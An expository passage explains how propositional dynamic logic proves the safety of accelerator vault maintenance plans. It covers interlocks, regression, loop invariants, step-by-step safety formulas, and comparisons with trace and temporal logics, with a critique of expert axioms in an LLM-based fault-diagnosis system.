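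An interlock needs some way to tell whether anybody is inside, and many facilities use keys for this. The *Concepts Rookie Book* (2025), a training manual for operators at Fermilab in the United States, describes keys that protect people in the tunnels from electrocution. The electrical safety system gets its permit only when all the keys for an enclosure are in their turned position. In the logic, this rule combines a definition with an interlock:

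permit ↔ (k₁ ∧ k₂ ∧ … ∧ kₙ)

¬permit → [energise]⊥

Here kᵢ means that key i is in its turned position. The proof also needs p → ¬permit to conclude that nobody is inside when the power comes on. That premise is true only if everyone who enters takes a key, so it is false if someone slips in behind a colleague without taking one. Listing it among the laws would repeat the earlier mistake, unless the door physically prevents such an entry.

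The beam can also have more than one off switch. In *A primary electron beam facility at CERN* (2020), at least two safety elements keep the beam out of each zone, one passive, such as a movable stopper, and one active, such as an interlock on a magnet's power supply. If x means that the stopper is in place and y that the magnet is off, the rules might be:

b → (¬x ∧ ¬y)

¬(x ∧ y) → [enter]⊥

Under the law, either element is enough to stop the beam, but the interlock requires both before anyone enters. If one fails while a person is inside, the other still keeps the beam off.

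*Controlling the CERN Experimental Area Beams* (2022) describes control software that adds a further check. The software keeps its own copy of the access system's conditions and verifies them before it opens a zone or turns on the beam. In dynamic logic, this check is a test before the action, φ?; on, whereas a hardware interlock is the rule ¬φ → [on]⊥. The interlock restrains every plan, including those with commands that bypass the software and its test.

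### Rules with exceptions

Many rules that experts give are true only most of the time. One such rule in Britz and Varzinczak's nuclear-plant example is that if the cooling is on, flipping the pile's switch normally leaves the cooling on. This is a frame law that allows exceptions. A hazard is defined as "pile on, cooling off", so this law implies that flipping the switch while the cooling is on *normally* avoids a hazard. Proving that it *always* does would require the strict frame law.

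The difference matters when the plant restarts after maintenance with both the pile and the cooling off. In Britz and Varzinczak's model, flipping the switch then leads either to a state with both on, which is the plant's most normal state, or to a hazardous state with the pile on and no cooling. Flipping the switch therefore normally avoids the hazard, but not always. The ranking of states is qualitative, so it doesn't show whether the hazardous outcome occurs once in ten restarts or once in a million.

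The logic is monotonic, which means adding a rule never cancels a conclusion that already followed. Someone writing the rules who finds an exception to a strict rule therefore has to edit that rule, because adding a second rule for the exception would leave the old conclusion in place.

For a safety proof, writing the exception into a strict rule is better, as Groote and Volk did for their flood barrier. The barrier may open only if the controller has set its traffic lights to red and the sensors confirm that they show red. Closing it requires only that the controller has set them to red. If closing also required confirmation, a single failed bulb could keep the barrier open during a flood. Because both rules are strict, a proof covers the failed bulb along with all the other cases. However, such rules can be long. One of their formulas takes more than 200 lines, mainly because of possible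 failures.

### Expert axioms for a language model's diagnoses

In *Agentic System with Modal Logic for Autonomous Diagnostics*, Sulc and Hellert (2025) wrote expert rules for an accelerator in modal logic and used them to check fault diagnoses, not plans. Their logic has no operators for actions, so it cannot express what a repair would do.

The system consists of several software agents, and a Kripke model represents each agent's beliefs. The possible worlds are complete descriptions of the accelerator, such as one with a cooling fault and one with no faults. An arrow leads from the agent's current world to each world that the agent considers a possible alternative or future. The box □ and the diamond ◇ range over those worlds.

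When a monitoring agent detects an anomaly, a language model picks the likely faulty subsystem from a fixed list. Ordinary code then turns that choice into a proposition, such as "cooling fault reported". A central agent collects the reports, and its language model proposes a cause. The central agent accepts the proposal only if it is consistent with the expert axioms and another agent, which stores the accelerator's layout, confirms that the subsystems are connected.

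Sulc and Hellert tested the system on a simulated accelerator sector with three fault scenarios:

- A cooling valve sticks, and a cavity that accelerates the beam with radio-frequency (RF) power overheats shortly afterwards.
- A klystron, the amplifier that supplies the RF power, partly fails, and the power drops at once.
- The klystron fails in the same way, and one time step later an unrelated vacuum pump develops a fault.

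The system diagnosed all three correctly. Sulc and Hellert's simulation used simple linear relationships and left out the behaviour of the beam itself, which they justify by their focus on the agents' reasoning. The language model proposed the right cause every time, so the axioms never had to reject a wrong one, and the researchers don't report a comparison run without the axioms. The results therefore show that the axioms did not block three correct diagnoses, but not whether they would block an incorrect one.

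The axioms also exclude different things from what Sulc and Hellert intended:

| Axiom | Intended effect | What the formula excludes |
|---|---|---|
| □(klystron fault → RF power fault) | reject theories that reverse cause and effect | a klystron report without an RF report |
| □¬(cooling fault ∧ klystron fault) | stop the model from treating two kinds of fault as one event | both reports together |
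| □(vacuum fault → ¬◇ RF fault is root cause) | block the theory that a vacuum fault caused the RF problem | an RF root cause after a vacuum report |

In the second scenario, the agents reported both a klystron fault and an RF power fault. The first axiom is then true whichever fault the language model names as the cause, because the formula doesn't mention causes. To reject the reversed theory that the RF fault is the root cause, the experts would need a proposition that expresses it, as in □(klystron fault → ¬ RF fault is root cause).

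The second axiom also rules out a possible state. A cooling system and a klystron can fail at the same time, and the agent would then have to reject a true description of the accelerator.

Sulc and Hellert meant the third scenario to test whether an unrelated vacuum fault would mislead the system, but they deliberately kept the fault below the threshold at which the monitoring agent reports it. The central agent never received a report, so the third axiom was vacuously true and had no effect on the diagnosis. They write that the axiom would have prevented a wrong diagnosis if the report had arrived. As printed, though, the formula rules out an RF fault as the root cause and leaves the vacuum fault as a candidate. If "RF fault" includes the klystron, the formula would have ruled out the correct diagnosis.

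A computer can also learn some of the rules from examples. In *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026), one program uses examples of compliant driving and one written rule to infer which movements a car may make. People can inspect the learned relation entry by entry, but the paper describes its case studies as illustrations, not benchmarks. An expert would also have to determine why a movement is missing from the examples. The rules may forbid it, it may be physically impossible, or no driver in the examples may have had a reason to make it.

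## Proving safety across sequences, choices, tests and loops

The action laws describe single steps, but a safety claim such as [off; open; enter; leave; close; on]¬e covers a whole plan. A few axioms each turn a box over a compound plan into boxes over its parts. Applying them repeatedly leaves only single actions, which the effect and frame laws cover. Loops also need a condition that every pass preserves, which someone has to find.

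### Taking a plan apart

Four of the axioms are equivalences, so they work in both directions.

- **Sequence:** [α;β]φ ↔ [α][β]φ. Every execution of α;β passes through a middle state, where α ends and β begins. So φ holds at the end of all of them exactly when [β]φ holds in every middle state.
- **Choice:** [α∪β]φ ↔ ([α]φ ∧ [β]φ). The pairs of α∪β are those of α together with those of β, so φ has to hold after each plan separately.
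- **Test:** [ψ?]φ ↔ (ψ → φ). A test can lead only from a state back to itself, and only if ψ is true there. If ψ is false, there is no execution to check.
- **Unfolding:** [α\*]φ ↔ (φ ∧ [α][α\*]φ). A repetition may stop before its first pass, so φ must already hold. Otherwise it makes one pass and is back at the start of a repetition.

The fifth, the induction axiom, works in one direction:

(φ ∧ [α\*](φ → [α]φ)) → [α\*]φ

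Suppose φ is true now and one more pass of α preserves it in every state that repeating α can reach. Any execution of α\* consists of finitely many passes, so φ remains true after each pass and is true at the end.

The unfolding axiom alone would not determine what repetition means. Schwarzentruber's lecture notes, *Tomorrow and Always, Locally and globally, knowledge and common knowledge... and EXPTIME!*, illustrate this with the natural numbers plus a point at infinity, where each pass of α adds one. If α\* could jump from any number straight to infinity, the unfolding axiom would still be true. But a proposition could then hold at every number and fail at infinity, which the induction axiom rules out.

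Two principles that hold for any necessity operator complete the system. First, [α](φ → ψ) and [α]φ together imply [α]ψ. Second, if φ is provable, so is [α]φ, a rule called *necessitation*. Together they yield *monotony*, the rule that if φ → ψ is provable, so is [α]φ → [α]ψ.

Necessitation also applies to the domain rules, because they are true in every state, but it does not apply to the starting condition. If someone adds b to the premises because the plan starts with the beam on, necessitation yields [off]b. Together with the effect law [off]¬b, this means off can never be executed. The starting condition should therefore go on the left of an implication, as in (b ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬p) → [α]¬e.

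Segerberg proposed these axioms, and Parikh proved them complete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Segerberg had attempted his own proof but found a flaw in it in early 1978 and repaired it only later. Parikh's *A Completeness Result for a Propositional Dynamic Logic* also covers an extension of the logic with an operation that runs programs backwards.

Completeness concerns formulas that are true in every model, while a safety proof takes domain rules as premises. For the vault this makes no difference. If Γ is the conjunction of all the rules, then

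[(off ∪ on ∪ open ∪ close ∪ enter ∪ leave)\*]Γ

means that the rules hold now and after any number of actions. "This formula implies the safety claim" is then a single PDL formula. If the claim is true in every vault that obeys the rules, that formula is valid, so a proof of it exists.

### Working backwards from the end

*Regression* starts with the condition wanted at the end and computes what must hold before the last step. With that as the new target, it repeats the computation for each earlier step, back to the start of the plan.

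For an action with a single outcome, Rintanen's *Regression for Classical and Nondeterministic Planning* computes what must be true before the action for a formula to be true afterwards. It replaces each proposition in the formula with the condition that either the action makes the proposition true, or the proposition is already true and the action does not make it false.

The plan "off; open" should end with ¬e true, where ¬e is ¬(b ∧ (d ∨ p)). The proof works backward from the last action. Open makes d true and leaves b and p unchanged, so replacing d with ⊤ gives ¬(b ∧ (⊤ ∨ p)), which simplifies to ¬b. Off makes b false, so replacing b with ⊥ gives ¬⊥, which is ⊤. Since ⊤ holds in every state, the plan ends safely from any starting state.

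The same argument as a derivation from the laws takes eight lines:

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬b → [open]¬b | frame law |
| 2 | ¬b → ¬e | definition of e |
| 3 | [open]¬b → [open]¬e | line 2, monotony |
| 4 | ¬b → [open]¬e | lines 1 and 3 |
| 5 | [off]¬b → [off][open]¬e | line 4, monotony |
| 6 | [off]¬b | effect law |
| 7 | [off][open]¬e | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | [off; open]¬e | line 7, sequence axiom |

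The proof uses only two action laws, one for open and one for off. It does not use the effect law [open]d, that the door is open after it is opened. That law is needed only to prove the converse, that opening the door with the beam on leads to exposure.

The full maintenance plan works the same way, but "enter" and "leave" are not always possible, and an impossible action makes every box formula true. Rintanen's version of regression avoids this by adding the action's precondition at each step. The table shows what must hold before each step, with and without that addition:

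| Step, from last to first | Box alone | Box and executability |
|---|---|---|
| on | ¬d ∧ ¬p | ¬d ∧ ¬p |
| close | ¬p | ¬p |
| leave | ⊤ | d ∧ p |
| enter | ⊤ | d ∧ ¬p |
| open | ⊤ | ¬p |
| off | ⊤ | ¬p |

The last three steps alone establish the claim in the middle column. After "leave" the vault is empty, "close" shuts the door, and then the beam may come on. Switching off the beam at the start isn't needed for this claim, which concerns only the end of the plan. The right-hand column ends with ¬p, so the plan is sure to run and end safely if nobody is in the vault at the start, as in state 100.

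With the worn latch, which may leave the door open, the box alone gives the odd starting condition p, meaning that somebody is already inside. The plan counts as "safe" in that case because "enter" is impossible and the plan gets stuck. Adding executability gives the more useful answer ⊥, which means that no starting state guarantees that this plan runs to a safe end.

### Hoare's rules and weakest preconditions

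Rintanen traces the substitution to C. A. R. Hoare's axioms for assignments and to Edsger Dijkstra's *weakest preconditions*, the least demanding conditions that guarantee a given result. The box corresponds to Dijkstra's weakest *liberal* precondition, which guarantees the result only for executions that finish. *Reasoning by Regression* uses the liberal version to analyse the problems nondeterministic actions cause for regression.

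A Hoare triple {A} α {B} is correct exactly when A implies [α]B, the weakest liberal precondition of B. Hoare's rule of composition derives {A} α;β {C} from {A} α {B} and {B} β {C}. In PDL, monotony turns B → [β]C into [α]B → [α][β]C. Combined with A → [α]B, this gives A → [α][β]C, which the sequence axiom turns into A → [α;β]C. The Stanford Encyclopedia derives Hoare's other rules for structured programs in the same way, except for his assignment axioms, which need a richer language.

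*Proof-Carrying Plans* (Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick, 2020) uses a composition rule of this kind for plans from automated planners. Each action becomes a triple, and a chain of triples proves that the plan leads from its initial state to its goal. In the paper's introductory example, a robot picks up a block from a table and puts it on another block.

A weakest precondition depends on what the action does, which the rules may not fully determine. Rosenschein therefore computed the weakest condition that could be *proved* sufficient from the rules. His method looks for sets of laws for the action whose conclusions together imply the target. It joins the conditions within each set with "and", then joins the results with "or".

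Suppose the rules for "close" include ¬d → [close]¬d, so closing never opens a shut door, but don't specify whether the latch works. The weakest provable condition for ¬d after "close" is then ¬d. If the vault's latch is sound, no condition is necessary, but this can't be proved from the rules. Rosenschein lost no solutions by using the weakest provable condition, because he accepted only plans that provably met their requirements.

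### When the switch may fail

Demolombe and colleagues turn regression into an algorithm inside modal logic. Each replacement removes one box, so the algorithm always stops, leaving a formula of ordinary propositional logic to check. But it splits [a](φ ∨ ψ) into [a]φ ∨ [a]ψ to reach the innermost propositions, and this step is valid only if a has at most one outcome.

That step fails for the unreliable switch, off ∪ skip. At 100, [off ∪ skip](b ∨ ¬b) is trivially true, but neither [off ∪ skip]b nor [off ∪ skip]¬b is true, because the beam may go off or stay on. The choice axiom has to separate the branches first. Rintanen likewise regresses through each possible outcome and joins the results with "and".

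For the plan "(off ∪ skip); open", this gives:

1. [(off ∪ skip); open]¬e ↔ [off ∪ skip][open]¬e, by the sequence axiom.
2. [open]¬e ↔ ¬b, as before, so the target for the switch is ¬b.
3. [off ∪ skip]¬b ↔ ([off]¬b ∧ [skip]¬b), by the choice axiom.
4. [off]¬b is true everywhere and [skip]¬b is the same as ¬b, so the whole condition is ¬b.

The plan is safe only if the beam was off to begin with. At 100 it was on, so the proof fails.

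The failed proof can also be used to find the dangerous execution. In state 100, the first half of line 3 is true and the second half, which comes from skip, is false. On that second branch, the switch does nothing, so the vault stays in 100. Then the door opens and the vault is in 110, which is exposure.

A test after the switch repairs the plan. If the beam is off, the crew opens the door. If it is still on, they leave the door shut and call a technician:

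(off ∪ skip); ((¬b?; open) ∪ (b?; call))

Let "call" be an action that is always possible and changes none of the three propositions. The proof again works backwards:

1. In the first branch, [¬b?; open]¬e ↔ (¬b → [open]¬e) ↔ (¬b → ¬b), which is always true.
2. In the second, [b?; call]¬e ↔ (b → [call]¬e) ↔ (b → ¬e). Since ¬e is true anyway when the beam is off, this is the same as ¬e.
3. By the choice axiom, the condition before the tests is ⊤ ∧ ¬e, which is ¬e.
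4. [off ∪ skip]¬e ↔ ([off]¬e ∧ ¬e) ↔ ¬e.

The repaired plan ends safely from every unexposed state, including 100. It may end unsafely from an exposed state. If somebody is already beside the live beam and the switch fails, the plan makes a telephone call and ends with that person still exposed.

### Whose choice it is

The repaired plan contains two different kinds of choice. The first depends on how a worn switch behaves, and the second on the state of the beam. The box covers every branch of both, and would also cover every branch of a choice that a planner made deliberately.

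Requiring every branch to be safe is too strict when the planner controls the choice. Suppose a controller can either press a reliable off switch or wait, and then opens the door. The program is still "(off ∪ skip); open", and the box claim at 100 is still false. But one safe branch is enough here, because a sensible controller will press the switch.

De Giacomo and Rosati, in *Reasoning about High-Level Robot Behaviors by Model Checking and Local Validity Tests*, define a separate formula for each situation. The formula afterS is true if some execution of a program terminates with φ true. It suits a robot that controls the choice points, as the robot programming language Golog assumes. The formula afterA is true if every execution terminates with φ true. The definitions differ only at a choice, where afterS uses "or" and afterA uses "and".

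Using the wrong one can be dangerous. If ∪ stands for the worn switch, the program still satisfies afterS from 100, because the switch may work. A planner that searches for one good execution would accept the plan, as if it could choose whether the hardware fails.

A planner that does control a choice can commit to a branch before the safety proof. It replaces off ∪ skip by off, and the box then covers only the uncertainty that remains. When the right branch depends on what happens first, the order of the operators expresses who chooses when:

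[off ∪ skip]⟨open ∪ call⟩¬e

However the switch behaves, some next step is then safe. This is true at 100, because the crew can open the door if the switch works and call if it fails. But the formula would also be true in a vault without a beam indicator, where the crew couldn't tell whether the switch had worked. To open the door if and only if the switch has worked, they need a test they can carry out.

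### A test that reads a faulty sensor

The test b? consults the beam itself, whereas a real controller consults a sensor. Let r mean "the sensor reports that the beam is on", and let "read" be an action that updates r and nothing else. The plan becomes:

(off ∪ skip); read; ((¬r?; open) ∪ (r?; call))

Regressing ¬e through the two branches gives the condition just after the reading:

(¬r → ¬b) ∧ (r → ¬e)

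If the sensor is accurate, r takes the value of b. Replacing r by b leaves ¬e, and the proof goes through as before.

If the reading can be wrong in either direction, the condition has to hold for both values of r. It reduces to ¬e when r is true and to ¬b when r is false. Together these amount to ¬b, and regression through the switch leaves ¬b unchanged. So the plan with a faulty sensor has the same starting condition as the plan without a test. The failed proof exposes an execution that needs two faults. The switch fails and the sensor wrongly reports that the beam is off, so the crew opens the door to a live beam.

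The proof needs the law b → [read]r, which means that the sensor always reports "beam on" when the beam is on. It does not need the converse law, ¬b → [read]¬r, so the sensor may give false alarms. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary call to the technician but exposes nobody. This is a reason to choose a sensor whose likely faults, such as a broken wire, produce the reading "beam on".

Engineers may also assume that the switch and the sensor never fail in the same run. A memory proposition can record a failed switch, and a law can require the reading to be accurate whenever that proposition is true. This restores the proof, but only under that assumption, which could be false if the switch and the sensor share a power supply.

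Formal accounts of sensing often assume that it is accurate. In De Giacomo and Rosati's system, after sensing q, a robot either knows q or knows ¬q, and the designer is responsible for keeping the robot's knowledge consistent with the world. Demolombe and colleagues report that Scherl and Levesque made a related assumption in earlier work, that an agent perceives completely and correctly which actions occur.

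### Loops and invariants

Suppose a remote camera inspects the vault's equipment while the beam is running, and the crew repeats the round as often as they like. Each round is

on; inspect; (off ∪ skip)

where "inspect" changes none of the three propositions and the switch is the unreliable one. Call the round ρ. The claim to prove is that ρ\* ends without exposure from 100.

Unfolding the loop does not complete the proof, because each use of the axiom leaves another [ρ\*] in the formula. Checking the rounds one by one does not complete it either. Schwarzentruber's notes describe the general obstacle. The statements "p holds after n passes", taken together for every n, contradict "p fails after some number of passes", but any finite number of them are consistent with it. A thousand safe rounds can still be followed by an unsafe one, unless the rules limit how many different states there can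 be.

Proofs about loops use an *invariant*, a condition I that every round ρ preserves. If I → [ρ]I is provable, the loop rule gives I → [ρ\*]I. This rule follows from the induction axiom, which requires both I and [ρ\*](I → [ρ]I). The conclusion assumes I, and necessitation gives the second requirement from the premise.

The obvious candidate, ¬e, does not work. Regressing it through the switch and then "inspect" leaves it unchanged, but regressing it through "on" gives ¬d ∧ ¬p. The premise of the loop rule would therefore be ¬e → (¬d ∧ ¬p), which is false in 010, where the beam is off and the door is open. That state counts as unexposed, but the next round starts by switching on the beam with the door still open.

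No round that starts from 100 ever reaches 010. Knowing only ¬e, however, the proof cannot exclude it, so it needs an invariant that records why the state is safe. That invariant is ¬d ∧ ¬p:

1. (¬d ∧ ¬p) → [ρ](¬d ∧ ¬p), because the frame laws keep the door and the person unchanged through "on", "inspect" and "off", and skip changes nothing.
2. (¬d ∧ ¬p) → [ρ\*](¬d ∧ ¬p), by the loop rule.
3. (¬d ∧ ¬p) → ¬e, by the definition of e.
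4. (¬d ∧ ¬p) → [ρ\*]¬e, from lines 2 and 3 by monotony.

State 100 satisfies ¬d ∧ ¬p, so any number of rounds starting there ends safely. The weaker invariant, ¬e, fails only because "on" can run while the door is open or somebody is inside. If an interlock prevented that, every round would preserve ¬e too.

The target for a loop in the middle of a plan is the condition that the later steps require. In "off; open; (enter; leave)\*; close; on", regression through the last two steps gives ¬p, so the vault must be empty when the visits end. Each visit preserves ¬p because it finishes with "leave", so the condition before the loop is also ¬p. Regression through "open" and "off" leaves ¬p unchanged. State 100 satisfies ¬p, so the plan is safe from there for any number of visits.

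### Where invariants come from

Regression can find the invariant. We start with ¬e and regress it through the round, which gives ¬d ∧ ¬p. Since ¬d ∧ ¬p implies ¬e, the conjunction of the two is just ¬d ∧ ¬p. Regressing this through another round changes nothing, so the search ends. In general, each regression either ends the search or rules out at least one more state. Finitely many propositions give finitely many states, so the search must end, and it ends at the weakest invariant that implies the safety condition.

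Rintanen's algorithm instead starts with every fact that is true in the starting state, which for 100 means b, ¬d and ¬p. For each fact and each action, it uses regression to check whether the action could make the fact false, given everything else still on the list. If so, it replaces the fact with weaker ones that have one more alternative, such as ¬d ∨ ¬b in place of ¬d. It repeats this until the list stops changing. Limiting the number of alternatives in each fact, in practice to two or three, keeps the search manageable.

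For the vault with its three interlocks and a limit of two, only ¬b ∨ ¬d and ¬b ∨ ¬p survive, apart from trivial facts. Together they are equivalent to ¬e, so the algorithm finds the safety condition without taking it as input. The two facts depend on each other. In state 110, somebody could walk through the open door and make ¬b ∨ ¬p false, and only ¬b ∨ ¬d excludes that state. Without the interlocks, neither fact survives, because the six actions can then reach all eight states from 100.

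These invariants hold after any sequence of actions, but a loop needs only invariants that its own actions preserve. The inspection round, for example, has the invariant ¬d, although other actions can open the door. Running the algorithm on only the loop's actions will find such invariants.

### Loops that may never end

With an unreliable switch, a crew might simply keep pressing until it works:

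while b do (off ∪ skip); open

Hoare's rule for such loops is that if every pass preserves A while the loop condition B holds, then A ∧ ¬B holds after the loop. Here B is b, so the loop can end only with the beam off, whatever the switch does. Opening the door is then harmless, so [while b do (off ∪ skip); open]¬e is provable from every state.

The proof does not show that the loop ends. If the switch never works, the crew presses it forever and no execution reaches "open". The box covers only executions that finish, and this guarantee is called *partial correctness*. *Total correctness* also requires every execution to finish. For example, every box formula is provable for "while ⊤ do skip", a loop that does nothing forever.

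A diamond formula does not guarantee that the loop ends. The formula ⟨while b do (off ∪ skip)⟩⊤ is true because the switch may work, but the switch could also fail every time. A diamond would be enough for programs with only one possible execution. In general, PDL cannot express that a program might run forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Robert Streett's 1982 extension, which adds a formula Δα that is true wherever α can repeat forever. In state 100, the failing switch makes Δ(b?; (off ∪ skip)) true, so the plan is partially but not totally correct.

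Limiting the number of presses solves the problem without a stronger logic. After three presses, the crew can apply the test from the repaired plan and either open the door or call a technician. Every execution then ends, and the proof for the repaired plan still applies because each further press preserves ¬e.

The endless version is worse if it starts in 101, where a person is shut in beside the live beam. That person is exposed for as long as the switch keeps failing, yet the formula [while b do (off ∪ skip); open]¬e is still true.

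## Safety at every step, not only at the end

A plan doesn't have to run forever to expose somebody without making the box formula false. Suppose the crew swaps the first two steps of the maintenance plan and opens the door before switching off the beam. The vault has no interlocks. Starting from 100, the two orders pass through these states:

| Plan | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
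| off; open; enter; leave; close; on | 100 | 000 | 010 | 011 | 010 | 000 | 100 |
| open; off; enter; leave; close; on | 100 | 110 | 010 | 011 | 010 | 000 | 100 |

The rows differ only in state 110, where exposure occurs. The formula [open; off; enter; leave; close; on]¬e is still true at 100, because the plan ends with the beam on, the door shut and nobody inside.

Putting a different formula after the box would not help. Both "off; open" and "open; off" lead from any state to the one where the beam is off, the door is open and the person is where they were. The two plans therefore have the same pairs of states, so in this vault [α]φ has the same truth value for both, whatever φ is. Harel and Singerman (1999) describe this as a general limit of PDL, which suits reasoning about a program's input and output but not about situations that arise while the program is running.

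### Building the claim from the text of the plan

The pairs of states leave out the middle of a run, but the text of the plan still lists every step. We can use the text to write a formula S(α), meaning "φ holds throughout α":

- S(a) = φ ∧ [a]φ
- S(ψ?) = φ
- S(α;β) = S(α) ∧ [α]S(β)
- S(α∪β) = S(α) ∧ S(β)
- S(α\*) = [α\*]S(α)

For a single action, the safety rule φ has to hold before and after it. A test changes nothing, so one check is enough. In a sequence of α followed by β, φ has to hold throughout α, and then throughout β from every state in which α can end. For a choice, φ has to hold throughout both branches. For a repetition, φ has to hold throughout every possible pass, however many passes came before it.

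S(α) abbreviates an ordinary PDL formula, so the axioms and regression still apply to it. The formula is longer than the plan, but its length grows at most with the square of the plan's length. De Giacomo and Rosati define almost the same formula under the name duringA, alongside afterS and afterA.

When φ is ¬e, S for the original plan amounts to seven checks, one for each state in its row of the table: ¬e, [off]¬e, [off; open]¬e and so on up to the full plan. All seven are true at state 100. For the reordered plan, the second check is [open]¬e, which is false at state 100.

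Regression shows which other starting states are safe. It works as before, except that we add ¬e to the target at every step:

| Before this step | Original order | Reordered |
|---|---|---|
| on | ¬d ∧ ¬p | ¬d ∧ ¬p |
| close | ¬p ∧ ¬(b ∧ d) | ¬p ∧ ¬(b ∧ d) |
| leave | ¬e | ¬e |
| enter | ¬e | ¬e |
| second step | ¬b (open) | ¬e (off) |
| first step | ¬e (off) | ¬b (open) |

If nobody is exposed at the start, the original plan exposes nobody at any step. The reordered plan is safe at every step only if the beam is already off at the start, which makes its "off" step pointless. The claim about the end of the plan reduced to ⊤ for both orders, so it doesn't distinguish them.

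### Runs that get stuck, and runs that never end

Suppose the vault is empty, but a crew believes a colleague is still inside and follows the plan "open; leave; close" from 100. The door opens onto a live beam, nobody is there to leave, and the plan is stuck in 110. It has no complete execution, so [open; leave; close]¬e is vacuously true. But S is false because one of its parts, [open]¬e, is false whether or not the later steps are possible.

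S does not replace the executability check, because it reduces to φ if the very first step is impossible.

S also covers endless runs, even though PDL cannot express that a run never ends. The plan reaches each state in an endless run after finitely many steps, and S covers every state reached this way. In the example where the person is shut in at 101 while the crew keeps pressing a dead switch, S is false at the start because ¬e is already false there.

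Loops need more care in the proof. An ordinary invariant only has to hold between passes. Take the round "open; off; close; on", repeated from 100. The condition ¬d ∧ ¬p holds before and after every round, so the loop rule proves that any number of rounds ends safely. Yet each round passes through 110. To prove S(ρ\*) from an invariant I, we have to show two things about the round ρ:

1. I → [ρ]I, "a round preserves the invariant";
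2. I → S(ρ), "a round that starts with the invariant is safe throughout".

The same invariant proves that the camera inspection, "on; inspect; (off ∪ skip)", is safe both at the end and at every step, since no step moves the door or a person. The round that opens the door fails the check at every step.

### Logics that record the whole run

Another solution, used in the logics below, is to define a program's meaning as the sequences of states it passes through, called *traces* or *paths*, rather than just pairs of initial and final states.

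Pratt proposed such a *process logic* in 1979, and several versions followed. According to Harel and Singerman, the version by Harel, Kozen and Parikh takes programs and boxes from dynamic logic and adds temporal connectives, one of them similar to "until". It can express more than PDL or temporal logic. An algorithm can decide whether a formula is valid, but nobody had shown that its running time stays below a fixed number of nested exponentials. Later versions were either provably worse in this respect or, in Harel and Singerman's view, harder to read.

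Their own proposal, computation paths logic, uses one set of operators for both programs and formulas. If skip stands for any single action (not, as elsewhere in this text, for doing nothing), then

α ∩ (skip\* · e · skip\*)

is true of the paths that carry out α and contain an exposed state somewhere along the way. The dot means "followed by", and ∩ means that the same path fits both descriptions. A negation sign in front turns this into a claim about a state, that no such path starts there, and this is a safety claim in one line. It is weaker than S in one respect. Only a complete run of α counts as an α-path, so "open; leave; close" from the empty vault has no paths at all and passes.

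In 2001, Beckert and Schlager added two operators to a dynamic logic for programs with variables and arithmetic in *A Sequent Calculus for First-order Dynamic Logic with Trace Modalities*. The formula αφ means that φ holds *throughout* α, and ⟨⟨α⟩⟩φ means that φ holds *at least once* during α. They added these operators because software designers often state a safety constraint for part of a program without fully specifying what that part should achieve.

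Several of their proof rules match the clauses of S. To prove x := tφ, one proves φ before and after the assignment. To prove α;βφ, one proves αφ and [α]βφ. The rule for "while ψ do α" has four premises:

- the invariant holds now;
- each pass preserves it, given that ψ is true;
- φ holds throughout a pass that starts with the invariant and ψ both true;
- φ follows from the invariant when ψ is false, for the case where the loop never starts.

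The worked example is an endless loop with two variables, starting at x = 0 and y = 1. If y is 1, a pass adds one to x, then sets y to 0 if x has reached 2 and to 1 otherwise. If y is not 1, the pass resets x to 0 and y to 1. The claim is that x always stays between 0 and 2. This claim cannot serve as the loop invariant, because it allows x = 2 and y = 1, and a pass from that state would raise x to 3.

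The paper's invariant requires, among other things, that x is 0 whenever y is 1. But the first pass ends with x = 1 and y = 1, so the loop does not preserve the invariant. The paper omits the derivation of the premise that it does, for lack of space. The claim is still true, and "x is between 0 and 2, and at most 1 whenever y is 1" works as an invariant. The error does not affect the proof rules, but other hand-written safety proofs can go wrong in the same way.

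Beckert and Schlager's programs have a single outcome in every state, so their logic does not cover the worn latch. If a program can have several outcomes, "at least once" could mean at least once in some trace or at least once in every trace. They report finding no sound rule for sequences under the "every trace" reading. "Throughout" is not ambiguous in a safety claim, because the claim must cover every trace.

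*Dynamic Logic with Trace Semantics*, by Beckert and Bruns, allows any temporal formula after the program, including "always ¬e" and rules that compare neighbouring states, such as "X never decreases from one state to the next". The paper also describes André Platzer's temporal version of differential dynamic logic, in which programs combine discrete steps with continuous motion. Its formulas can express "on every trace, φ always holds" and "on some trace, φ eventually holds", but temporal operators can't be nested further. Its proof system is incomplete, which Beckert and Bruns attribute largely to the continuous state space. A more recent paper, *A Sequent Calculus For Trace Formula Implication* (2025), concerns a specification language that can express at least as much as the programs it describes.

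### What temporal logic says more easily

Most engineers would probably try temporal logic first for the rule "nobody is ever exposed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls temporal logics the chief logics in theoretical computer science today. One of the two main kinds, *linear* temporal logic (LTL), describes a single run, and a system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do. The other kind, *branching* temporal logic, such as CTL, can also express that some run from the present state has a property.

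Ahrendt (2023) contrasts LTL with dynamic logic by their arrows. LTL has a chain of worlds with one kind of arrow, "next", while dynamic logic has a separate operator for each action. Four claims about the vault show the consequences:

| Claim | Temporal logic | PDL |
|---|---|---|
| nobody is ever exposed | G ¬e | S(α), with ¬e for φ |
| once the door has opened, the beam stays off until a search | G(d → (¬b W search)) | S(α), with b → s for φ |
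| whatever happens, the crew can still get to an empty vault with the beam off | AG EF(¬b ∧ ¬p) | [any\*]⟨any\*⟩(¬b ∧ ¬p) |
| after plan α, plan β exposes nobody | needs markers for the position in the plan | [α]S(β) |

G means "always" and F means "eventually". W means "until", but it also allows the search never to happen, provided the beam then stays off. A means "on every run" and E means "on some run". In the right-hand column, "any" means the choice among all the vault's actions.

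The first claim is shorter in temporal logic because G applies to the whole run, whatever the program looks like. In the second, "search" is true just after a completed search. LTL can express the order directly, whereas PDL needs the memory proposition s and action laws to keep it up to date. The third claim cannot be expressed in LTL because it concerns what the crew could do, not only what happens. De Giacomo and Rosati give a similar claim that a robot can still find a plan to charge its batteries in every state it can reach. They write it in the modal mu-calculus, a logic that allows formulas to refer to themselves and includes both PDL and CTL.

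PDL has the advantage in the fourth claim. Basic temporal logics have no names for plans, so the plan becomes part of the model, and a formula can refer to a point in it only through labels such as "the crew is at step 3". If someone edits the plan, the model changes and we have to repeat the check. In PDL the plan is part of the formula, so we can prove S(β) once from some starting condition and reuse the result in every plan that contains β, provided the steps before β establish that condition. One formula can also compare two plans, as S(α) ∧ ¬S(β) does for the two orders of the maintenance work.

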